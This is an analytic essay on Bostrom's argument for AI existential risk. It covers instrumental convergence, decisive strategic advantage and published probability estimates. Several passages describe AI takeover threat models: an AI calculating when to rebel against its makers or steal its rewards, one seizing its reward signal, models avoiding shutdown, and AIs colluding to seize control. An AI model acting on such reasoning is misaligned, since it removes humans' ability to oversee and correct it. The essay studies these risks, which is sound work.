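All these writers accept that an agent with random goals would favor some choices over others, often including those that keep its options open, but that this doesn't by itself lead to a catastrophe. Gallow calls for empirical work on what AI systems will want, if they want anything. Thorstad asks for assumptions about how the systems learn. Tarsney says his arguments don't rule out that future AI systems could predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

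Gallow and Tarsney disagree more about how worrying the tendency is. Gallow warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People picking a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't at all likely to choose either. This is a good answer to someone who forecasts catastrophe from the convergence thesis alone. Tarsney addresses a different worry, saying that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to be concerned about. That matters to someone deciding whether to take precautions, though his proofs don't establish that the chance is anywhere near a half.

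An AI might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about its goals, we should think it equally likely to have an intrinsic liking for it, so AIs could still tend to seek power overall. But developers are not in that position, because they can try to train such a dislike into a system and test whether it lasts.

The pursuit premise is easier to defend than a claim about every agent with random goals, because it concerns an AI that already has a goal that conflicts with human survival or control. If that AI also has a decisive lead, its attempts to gain power are unlikely to fail, which removes one of Gallow's main reasons for doubting that it would try. It might still hold back if its goal were easy to satisfy, or if gaining power meant giving up something else it valued. To judge the premise for a particular system, we would need to know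 how much it could gain from more power and what else it values.

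## Ask whether the result would be a catastrophe, and what being first adds

An AI can seek resources without causing a catastrophe, for example by renting a few extra servers to finish a calculation. The argument therefore also needs the extent premise, that the AI will seek resources and power on a large enough scale, and with enough success, to cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom supports the claim about scale by arguing that even a modest goal may give an AI no reason to stop. Whether the AI succeeds depends on how powerful it is compared with everybody else.

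### From a salary to world domination

Thorstad makes three claims, each stronger than the last. The first, Goal Realization, is that power would help achieve many goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would be likely to seek power. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would be likely to pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

The first two claims fit Thorstad, who hopes to receive his salary every month but wouldn't rob a bank to get more. Even fewer people try to rule the world than rob banks. He thinks this is partly because they fear failure, but also because most people find world domination unappealing. We could watch people like this earn money for years without learning whether they would rob a bank. Similarly, the models that avoided a shutdown to finish their math problems are at most evidence for Goal Pursuit.

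Only Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would support the extent premise, and it would support only half of that premise, because it leaves open whether the agents succeed. A man who plots to conquer the world from his garage is pursuing power to a catastrophic degree, but he poses little danger to the world.

### Why a modest goal might never be finished

Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. It keeps working after it has made them, because it can't be certain that it has. He also considers an AI with a wider target, for which any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 is equally good. This doesn't solve the problem. The target is easy to hit, but the AI's memory or senses might be wrong, so it still has a reason to count again.

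This could go on forever. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has failed, and each round of checking and repair halves that chance. After thirty rounds the chance of failure is about one in a trillion, but another round would still reduce it. An AI that cares only about succeeding will therefore carry on, and may build more computers to look for mistakes it hasn't thought of.

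Doubt leads to unlimited activity only if the AI also has nothing to lose by continuing, as Bostrom assumes. Suppose instead that the AI loses something it cares about in each round, and the loss is as bad for it as a one-in-a-million drop in its chance of success. With the same figures as before, the ninth round is worth about two in a million, so the AI does it. The tenth is worth slightly less than one in a million, so it stops. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a goal that penalizes plans with very wide effects on the world.

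Bostrom also applies the argument to an AI that wants only a high reward signal. Such an AI could take control of the signal and set it to the maximum. He argues that it would not then lose interest in the world, as one might expect, because even a heroin addict has to secure the next supply. The AI would want its signal to last as long as possible, so it could always use another backup system or more computers to search for threats. He calls this kind of failure infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal and so prevents humanity from achieving what it could have.

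His most striking example is an AI whose final goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is true. To do so, it converts the solar system into material for computing, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. Nobody asked this AI to maximize anything. The answer is a single, harmless fact, and the damage comes entirely from the machinery for finding it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that a well-known AI textbook attributes a similar story to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field.

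### What a harmless proof would test

Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system like today's to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it does so without taking over the world's computers. Someone might think this refutes Bostrom's story.

It would be only a weak test of Bostrom's claim, which concerns an AI with a decisive strategic advantage and a single final goal. The mathematician's system has no such advantage, and the proof is not its only final goal. The proof is a task that a person gives to a system trained to follow instructions and do many other kinds of work. Both people who believe Bostrom's story and people who don't would expect a system like this to behave harmlessly.

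Some invented figures show how weak the test is. A reader thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Bostrom is right about single-minded AIs with decisive power. She expects the mathematician's system to behave harmlessly with probability 0.99 if Bostrom is right and 0.999 if he is wrong. Learning that it did behave harmlessly should lower her 0.5 only to about 0.498.

Such a proof would be more informative about the kind of AI that people need to build. In Bostrom's story, someone gets an answer to a hard mathematical question by making it an AI's final goal. If people can get the answer by assigning the question as a task, long before any AI could take over the solar system, they have less reason to create the machine in the story. That would count against the selection premise, but it wouldn't show what the machine would do if somebody did create it.

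### Goals that would let an AI stop

Having several goals would not necessarily stop an AI from taking everything, even though time spent counting paperclips is time lost for its other goals. An AI that wanted a million paperclips and a million staples could divide the solar system between the two goals. Competing goals protect people only if at least one of them gives the AI a reason to leave people enough to live on.

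A deadline may help more. Gallow's AI that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources before it sets off, but after the delivery it might start checking whether the milk had really arrived. If its goal were to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, nothing it did after that could change whether it had succeeded, so it would have no reason to continue. It might still do something drastic during the ten minutes.

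The philosopher Bales makes a similar distinction between broad and narrow goals in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. A stock-trading system with a broad goal might try to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. A system with a narrow goal might advise, within the next minute, whether to make a particular trade. By his definition, narrow goals also give a system no reason to care about tiny improvements in its chance of success. He considers it an open empirical question which kind of goal future systems will have, but he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

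The reading guide *Superintelligence 12* adds that an AI would have less reason to invest in vast infrastructure if it disliked risk. In the discussion below the guide, a reader proposes ruling out such infrastructure by giving the AI the goal of making ten paperclips and then doing nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. The reader argues that an AI that couldn't understand the second half of this instruction couldn't understand the first half either.

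That goal was hard to build when programmers had to write goals in code, as the reader recognized. It is easier to express now that AI systems understand ordinary language, but a system can understand an instruction without having it as a final goal. The proposal shows that a capable agent could have a goal that gives it a reason to stop, but not that developers will choose such goals. They may not want to, because a system that stops after ten paperclips is less useful than one that can run a factory.

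The guide also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their masters. He thinks people who fear this are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker is right that being smart is different from wanting to dominate, and Bostrom agrees. The AI in the Riemann story threatens people because they are made of material it can use to get its answer, not because it wants to rule them.

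Bostrom himself describes an AI that might be content with very little. Its makers design it to want certain secret sequences of numbers, which they hand over one at a time as rewards. The first sequence gives it 99% of all the utility it could ever get, the second gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI has a 1% risk of missing each sequence if it serves its makers, and a 2% risk of missing the next one if it rebels. Rebelling then lowers its expected utility by 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099, of the maximum. All the later sequences together are worth only 0.01, and a loyal AI can expect to get about 98% of that. Even if rebelling guaranteed the later sequences, the AI would gain only about 0.0002 from them, so it should stay loyal.

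Bostrom suggests a stranger reason why a modest goal might make an AI hold back. The AI might suspect that it is in a computer simulation run by someone who rewards cooperation. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it will mostly ignore this possibility, because it could make far more of them in a real universe than in a simulated one. If it wants only 45 virtual paperclips, a simulation could satisfy it completely, so it has to take the possibility seriously. Bostrom thinks such an AI might decline to take over the world even with a decisive strategic advantage. He calls this esoteric, and it would be reckless to rely on it. But even on his own account, an AI that would gain something by taking over might not do so.

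### What a decisive lead changes

The AI that wants secret numbers stays loyal only because rebellion is riskier than waiting. Bostrom points out that it might not trust its makers, who could change their minds, raise their standards or become unable to provide the numbers. Suppose it estimates a 3% chance of losing the next sequence for one of these reasons. If stealing the numbers has a 10% chance of failing, the AI should wait. If a decisive lead cuts that chance to 0.1%, it should steal them, even though its goal hasn't changed.

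Laws work in a similar way. Bostrom imagines a billionaire who sets up a charitable foundation that becomes more powerful than she is. Whatever its aims, the foundation has reason to obey the law and pay its staff properly, because otherwise the authorities could fine it or shut it down. No court could do this to an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, so the AI would obey the law only if it had some other reason to.

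Tarsney reaches a related conclusion from his work on random agents. His definitions of power often fail to rank an agent's options, but they do rank absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility could do better. Real agents will never have absolute power, but Tarsney shows that coming very close would be almost as attractive. He expects most such agents to find it tempting unless they already have very good prospects without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

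The more an AI would gain from power, the lower the chance of success that justifies seeking it. Let *S* be the utility an AI expects if it doesn't seek power, and *V* the utility it expects if it seeks power and succeeds. If failure is worth 0, the AI should try when its chance of success is greater than *S*/*V*. The values in the table are invented.

| Situation | *S* | *V* | Chance of success needed |
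|---|---|---|---|
| Near-absolute power within reach, poor prospects without it | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Near-absolute power within reach, good prospects without it | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Only a little more influence within reach, poor prospects without it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

The last row resembles what Tarsney calls a multipolar world, in which many agents have power and even the strongest can't hope to control everything. Seeking power there is risky and may mean giving up other good things, such as a quiet private life. He thinks instrumental convergence might be of little use for predicting how AIs would behave in such a world. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of an AI with a real chance of near-absolute power, the kind Bostrom's first-mover premise describes.

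If an AI has a decisive lead, its chance of taking over successfully is close to 1, so the risk of failure that would hold back a weaker AI hardly matters. It should then take over whenever *V* is noticeably greater than *S*, however good its prospects already are.

But a decisive lead doesn't guarantee that *V* is greater than *S*. As Gallow observed, a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, however intelligent it is. An AI that hates killing people would still hate it if nobody could fight back. For that AI, *V* includes all the killing it had to do, and may be lower than *S*. If it is, no chance of success would be high enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Gallow adds that even having more options can be a burden, because an agent has to spend time choosing between them and others may resent the agent for having them.

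Being first removes the danger of failing and may save the AI time and effort, but it doesn't remove any objection the AI has to the takeover itself. An AI that cares only about digits of pi has no such objection, but if an AI has some concern for people, the result depends on how strong that concern is.

### Whether one AI has to be far ahead

If no AI has a decisive lead, each has more reason to be careful. Bales compares AIs with countries, which sometimes go to war for what they want but often find it safer to trade. If an AI attacked, people could try to shut it down, with help from any AIs they still controlled. They could also form alliances with some AIs against others. An AI that wanted human labor or cooperation might therefore do better to pay for it.

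A balance of power among AIs doesn't necessarily protect people, even though it protects each AI from the others. Bales considers a group of AIs that make a binding agreement to seize control together and then promote the goals of every member. If this were easy enough, even AIs with narrow goals might join. He notes that this assumes a lot about how powerful AIs will be and how well they can coordinate. He also mentions that, even without an agreement, many systems that each take a small amount could together leave people with too little.

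Other writers describe catastrophes in which no AI has to seize control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI gradually replaces human work and thought. People influence these systems partly by voting and by choosing what to buy, and that influence could weaken even if AI improved only in small steps. Many AIs could displace humanity this way without any of them being far ahead of the rest.

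Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI, rather than a sudden takeover, could weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her scenario, set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, criminals attack power grids through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People misusing AI do much of the damage, so her scenario has less to do with AIs displacing people than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

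These arguments show that humanity could face an existential catastrophe from AI even if the first-mover premise is false. But they replace Bostrom's argument rather than repair it, and they need their own evidence, in particular about why people would fail to correct the problem over years or decades. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, asks whether people could simply deal with such problems as they emerge. The question is reasonable for a slow decline, though people have often noticed a problem and failed to agree on what to do. It has much less force against an AI with a decisive lead, because by the time people noticed the problem, they could no longer fix it.

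It is also hard to tell how far ahead anybody is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that the belief that a race with China is already underway has taken hold in the United States, although China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Rivals could therefore disagree about who is leading.

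Even a clear lead might not be decisive. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about what a country could do if it reached superintelligence before its rivals. Some worry that it could find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines, or build an impenetrable missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such plans and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead.

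Fearon's doubt applies to an AI acting for itself as well as to a country using one, since the AI would face the same submarines. Espionage offers less protection against such an AI. If spies stole the AI itself, both countries would have a system with the same final goals, and the two copies might have more reason to cooperate with each other than with their owners.

These doubts about how large a lead would be, and how much it would help, somewhat weaken the first-mover premise but don't refute it. Bostrom claims only that the first superintelligence *may* gain a decisive advantage, and in his example the leader is just six months ahead. Close competition may also make the other premises more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, and a developer with a rival close behind has less time to find out what goals its AI has.

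### When losing control is a catastrophe

Bales points out that even if AIs gain power, it doesn't follow that people will lose it. Instrumental convergence is mainly about power *to* do things, such as cure diseases or build computers, and one agent can gain this kind of power without taking it from another. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich while making other people healthier and more capable.

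In a simpler example from Tarsney, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so meek that they would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. An AI whose goal conflicts with human survival or control will usually be in that position, so the gap is less serious for Bostrom's argument than for a general claim about AIs and power.

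Bales then separates three ways in which people could lose power:

- Domination: AIs have illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach whose team has agreed to follow instructions also has power over people, but doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
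- Disenfranchisement: people no longer have a say in the direction that civilization takes.

An AI would have most reason to control people if it was strong enough to do so but still needed their labor or feared their resistance. Bales calls this range of abilities the Goldilocks zone, and he isn't sure it exists. An AI far beyond it would have little to gain from giving people orders. But if its goals were broad enough, it might still take the resources people need to live. A superintelligence with a very large lead may therefore be more likely to incapacitate people than to dominate them.

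A superintelligence may also be able to spare people while giving up very little. Bales describes a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources, while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so leaving the Sun and its planets to humanity would mean giving up roughly one star in 100 billion. The AIs would sacrifice a larger share at first, when the Earth held all the factories and power stations they could reach. They might also have to stop people from building a rival superintelligence, but Bales thinks that removing a human threat might require restricting only a few dangerous technologies.

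Even if sparing humanity would barely hinder an AI's goals, the AI would still need a reason to do it. An AI that cares only about digits of pi would give up some digits by leaving the Earth alone, and would get nothing in return. Bales suggests that a minimal concern for human beings, or fear of retaliation with weapons, could be enough to make an AI hold back. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage would have little to fear from such weapons, so its restraint would probably have to come from its own values, although these might need to include only a slight preference for letting people live as they choose.

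If people kept the Earth but lost the rest of the galaxy, it isn't obvious whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Everyone could be alive, prosperous and free to run their own towns and countries, so daily life might be better than it is now. But humanity would have permanently lost its say over almost everything it might have reached. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement and deliberately leaves open how bad it would be. He thinks this depends partly on whether the AIs' civilization is morally desirable, and on whether morality demands that vast resources go toward improving the universe.

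Loss of control can even be good, depending on who loses it and to whom. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control over society is different from the loss of democratic control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to an AI that shared their values and was better at acting on them. Thorstad mentions philosophers who might not consider even a future without humanity a catastrophe, for example because wiser and more numerous beings could replace us.

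The AIs in Bostrom's argument are not like that. An AI that filled the galaxy with computers calculating digits of pi would leave almost nothing of value there, even if it spared everybody on Earth. That would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Someone worried only about extinction would not count it as one. That person and Bostrom could agree about every premise and every fact and still estimate the likelihood of catastrophe differently.

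## Put probabilities on the argument

The repaired argument is valid, but nobody is certain of all its premises. The remaining step is to estimate how much of that doubt carries over to the conclusion.

### How doubt adds up

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives a rule for how uncertain the conclusion of a valid argument can be. A statement's uncertainty is 1 minus its probability, and the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, but no higher. Four premises with a probability of 0.9 each have a total uncertainty of 0.4, so the conclusion's probability is at least 0.6. With four premises at 0.8, the minimum falls to 0.2, and with five it falls to 0.

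Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and each of four premises is false in 10 of them. If no two premises are false in the same future, then 40 futures contain a false premise, and the argument gives no reason to expect a catastrophe in any of those. But if all four premises are false in the same 10 futures, the conclusion is true in at least 90. So the probability that all four premises are true can be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how much they tend to fail together.

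Only premises the conclusion depends on count toward the sum, so doubt about the orthogonality thesis adds nothing unless it changes how likely someone thinks the selection premise is.

### Why the probabilities should be conditional

To estimate the probability that two things both happen, instead of finding a worst case, we multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second *given that the first happens*.

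Suppose that the first superintelligence gains decisive power in 50 of the 100 futures and has dangerous goals in 40. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.4 gives the correct probability of both only if dangerous goals are equally common in futures with and without decisive power. They may not be. An AI that improves very quickly may leave its developers little time to check its goals, so dangerous goals might turn up in 30 of the 50 futures with decisive power and in only 10 of the others. Both then happen in 30 futures rather than 20, and the correct calculation is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

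Conditional probabilities also avoid a quirk of logic. The pursuit premise is that *if* an AI has a dangerous goal, it will seek power. Logicians usually count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. So someone who gave dangerous goals a probability of 0.1 would have to give the pursuit premise at least 0.9, even if she was sure that no AI would ever seek power. With a conditional probability, she would instead estimate how often an AI *with* a dangerous goal would seek power, and she would answer zero.

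For the repaired argument, the calculation is:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(decisive power) × P(dangerous goals, given decisive power) × P(seeks power, given both) × P(goes far enough, given all three)

### Three imagined judges

The three people in this table are imaginary, and their figures are illustrative. All three assume that somebody builds a superintelligence. The instrumental convergence thesis has no separate row, because someone who doubts that power would help can lower their figure for pursuit.

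| Premise, given the ones above it | Pessimist | Middle judge | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive power | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Selection | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Pursuit | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Extent | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **All four** | **0.65** | **0.084** | **0.0009** |

The middle judge thinks an AI with dangerous goals would probably seek power and would probably go far enough to cause a catastrophe. She still puts the overall probability at about 1 in 12. The pessimist's result is about 700 times the skeptic's, although their figures for any one premise differ by at most a factor of 18.

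To find out which disagreement matters most, we can start with the middle judge and replace one of her figures at a time.

| Figure replaced | Result with the skeptic's figure | Result with the pessimist's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive power | 0.034 | 0.134 |
| Selection | 0.011 | 0.189 |
| Pursuit | 0.036 | 0.114 |
| Extent | 0.042 | 0.133 |

The selection premise moves the result most, from about 1% to 19%, because the judges disagree about it more than about any other premise. Its place in the argument gives it no extra weight, since halving any of the four figures would halve the result. With other judges, another premise could matter more.

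Changing one premise also moves a pessimist's result more than a skeptic's, because the product is large only when all four probabilities are high. If the pessimist accepted the skeptic's figure for selection and kept her other three, her result would fall from 0.65 to about 0.04. If the skeptic accepted the pessimist's figure, his result would rise only to about 0.016.

None of these results is the total probability of catastrophe, because people could also misuse a superintelligence or gradually lose control to many AIs. If each judge gives a probability of 0.02 to catastrophe when this argument's route fails, the totals are about 0.66, 0.10 and 0.021. The pessimist's figure hardly changes, but the skeptic's becomes more than 20 times larger, and nearly all of it now comes from risks outside Bostrom's argument.

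### What the published estimates assume

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom, or "P(doom)", and that people count different outcomes as doom. Estimates also differ in whether they assume somebody builds a superintelligence and in how many years they cover.

The best-known calculation is from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

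0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini borrowed the last four for their argument about language agents, and those four multiply to about 0.1. The first two are the probability that by 2070 people can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and the probability that there are strong incentives to build them. So the 5% is a forecast for 2070 that allows for the possibility that nobody builds such systems.

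Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on the number. His lowest and highest plausible inputs gave results of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest, because his 0.65 reflects his 2021 expectations about AI progress. Raising only that input to 0.95 would give about 7.5%.

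In 2023, a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) reviewed the same six premises and put their combined probability at 1%. They thought capable systems were more likely, and would be harder to make safe, than Carlsmith did. But they gave only 0.05 to the step from serious damage to the disempowerment of humanity, where he gave 0.4. Their main disagreement with him was therefore about something close to the extent premise.

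Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead list four ways humanity might survive. Science might fail to produce extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If neither happens, the AI's goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, one after another, until one lands heads and humanity survives. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails.

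They calculate the probability of destruction using different estimates for the four ways of surviving. If each has a 0.9 chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If each has a 0.5 chance, it is about 6%, and if each has a 0.1 chance, it is about 66%. They think the 0.9 figure is too optimistic because they see serious difficulties with all four. "Destruction" covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years.

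Their totals include the chance that nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI, so we have to remove the first two coins to compare them with the three judges' figures. The person who gives every coin an even chance then gets 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, instead of 6%. One of their imagined optimists about a ban goes from 48% to 72%, because that person's moderate hope is only that people will not build such AI.

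The most recent figures from people who work on these risks come from a February 2026 survey. Before a summit on existential risk, the organizers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the mean was 34.1% and the median 25%. The mean is higher because a few people gave very high figures, including nine who answered 70% or more.

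The question did not mention AI, so the answers include the risk from nuclear war and engineered diseases. It also did not ask people to assume that anybody builds a superintelligence. Some respondents said that permanent disempowerment might not be a catastrophe if the future still reflected human values. The sample is a bigger problem, because few people attend a summit on existential risk unless they already think the risk is serious. One critic also objected that the organizers had invited people partly for sharing a particular set of ideas. The survey is good evidence of what this group believes, but it can't show what a neutral group would conclude from the same arguments.

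A 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences had a less selected sample. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if somebody develops AI that can outperform people at every task. The same paper quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as giving a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That might include disasters humanity could recover from.

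Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports a figure above 95% for Yudkowsky, taken from a list on Wikipedia, and 50% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, not that readers should be more than 90% confident of this. He thinks someone who knows nothing else about the subject should not come away from a short introductory book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares are.

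Different conditions explain some of the gap between these numbers, but much real disagreement remains. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and much less about values. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a system that modifies itself. Evidence could in principle bring them closer, which would be harder if they disagreed about whether extinction was bad.

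### Does splitting the argument make the answer too low?

In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a probability of 50% and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. Yudkowsky used the case in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* to argue that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

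Yudkowsky describes three mistakes. People don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer moderate probabilities, which become tiny when multiplied.

Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he observed that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ after *n* steps, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. When Soares tested himself, he got 77% with a three-step version of the argument (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95) and 69% with all six steps, although he was estimating the same thing.

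Carlsmith replied that multiplying probabilities is right when a claim really does require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning. He thought the argument about AI needs at least about three steps, since people have to build the systems, fail to make them safe, and then lose control of them. His own three-step version also gives about 5%, though he had spent a long time thinking in terms of the six steps before he made it. He found some of the criticism persuasive, and considered raising his probability that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to the disempowerment of humanity.

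Multiplying correct conditional probabilities always gives the correct answer. The important mistake is using figures that aren't really conditional, and the middle judge could easily make it. Suppose she thinks aligning a superintelligence is equally likely to be hard or easy. She makes a separate set of estimates for each case, then averages them.

| Premise | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy | Average |
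|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive power | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Selection | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Pursuit | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Extent | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **All four** | **0.27** | **0.005** | |

The averages are the figures she gave before, and multiplying them gives 0.084. But the correct probability is the average of 0.27 and 0.005, which is about 0.14. Her mistake was to leave her later figures unchanged after supposing that the AI has dangerous goals. Such goals are 15 times as likely if alignment is hard, so once she supposes that the AI has them, she should be nearly sure that alignment is hard and raise her figures for pursuit and extent to about 0.88 and 0.79.

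This correction is substantial, but it doesn't make the middle judge a pessimist. To get from 0.084 to Soares's 77%, she would have to change her beliefs about the world as well as her method.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a similar calculation when reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He gave a probability of 0.9 to somebody building dangerous AI systems, 0.3 to ordinary training failing to align them, 0.3 to more sophisticated methods also failing, 0.4 to people not shutting the systems down after a near miss, and 0.8 to the AIs being able to defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. He knew of Yudkowsky's objection and said each figure already assumed the earlier failures. Harms answers that saying so does not make it true. If ordinary training failed because alignment is very hard, more sophisticated methods would be more likely to fail too. Raising the second 0.3 to 0.7, for example,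 would raise the product to about 6%.

The bias can also go the other way. Harms gives a deliberately bad example in which somebody gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years. A 1% risk sounds modest for any single year, but 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so the probability of destruction over the century is about 63%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes a related mistake, in which somebody lists many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and adds them up. Ten routes to catastrophe at 0.1 each would add up to 1, making catastrophe look certain.

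Soares recommends comparing a many-step case for catastrophe with a many-step case for survival. He imagines somebody who thinks humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community. If she gives these conditions probabilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.6, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, so this is the second of Yudkowsky's mistakes, applied to survival instead of catastrophe. The comparison is still a useful check, because somebody who gets 5% for catastrophe one way and 77.5% the other has contradicted herself and should work out which figures she doesn't believe.

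### From a probability to a decision

People who agree that the probability of catastrophe is high can still disagree about whether to build a superintelligence, because the decision also depends on what success would bring, what would happen without one, and whose interests count.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves the probability of catastrophe open and asks how high it could be before building a superintelligence stopped being worthwhile. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but the disease will kill the patient if left untreated.

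His simplest model counts only the interests of people who are alive now. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that a superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it increases their life expectancy when:

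(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%, so even the pessimist's 0.66 would be too low to justify rejecting the gamble. But the result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success would extend the average from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be about 33%, and the pessimist should refuse.

The simple model also compares building a superintelligence immediately with never building it. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best choice is often a delay, usually of less than ten years. Waiting has a downside in this model because people go on dying of other causes. If the risk starts out extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to build a superintelligence.

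Bostrom leaves for later work the view that also counts people not yet born. Extinction would be much worse on that view. Suppose, to use another invented figure, that for each person now alive, future generations would live a total of 10,000 years with or without a superintelligence, unless it kills everyone first. Building it immediately is then better than never building it only if (1 − *x*) × 11,400 is greater than 10,040, so *x* must be below about 12%. The middle judge's estimate of 10% is just under that limit, and the pessimist's is far above it.
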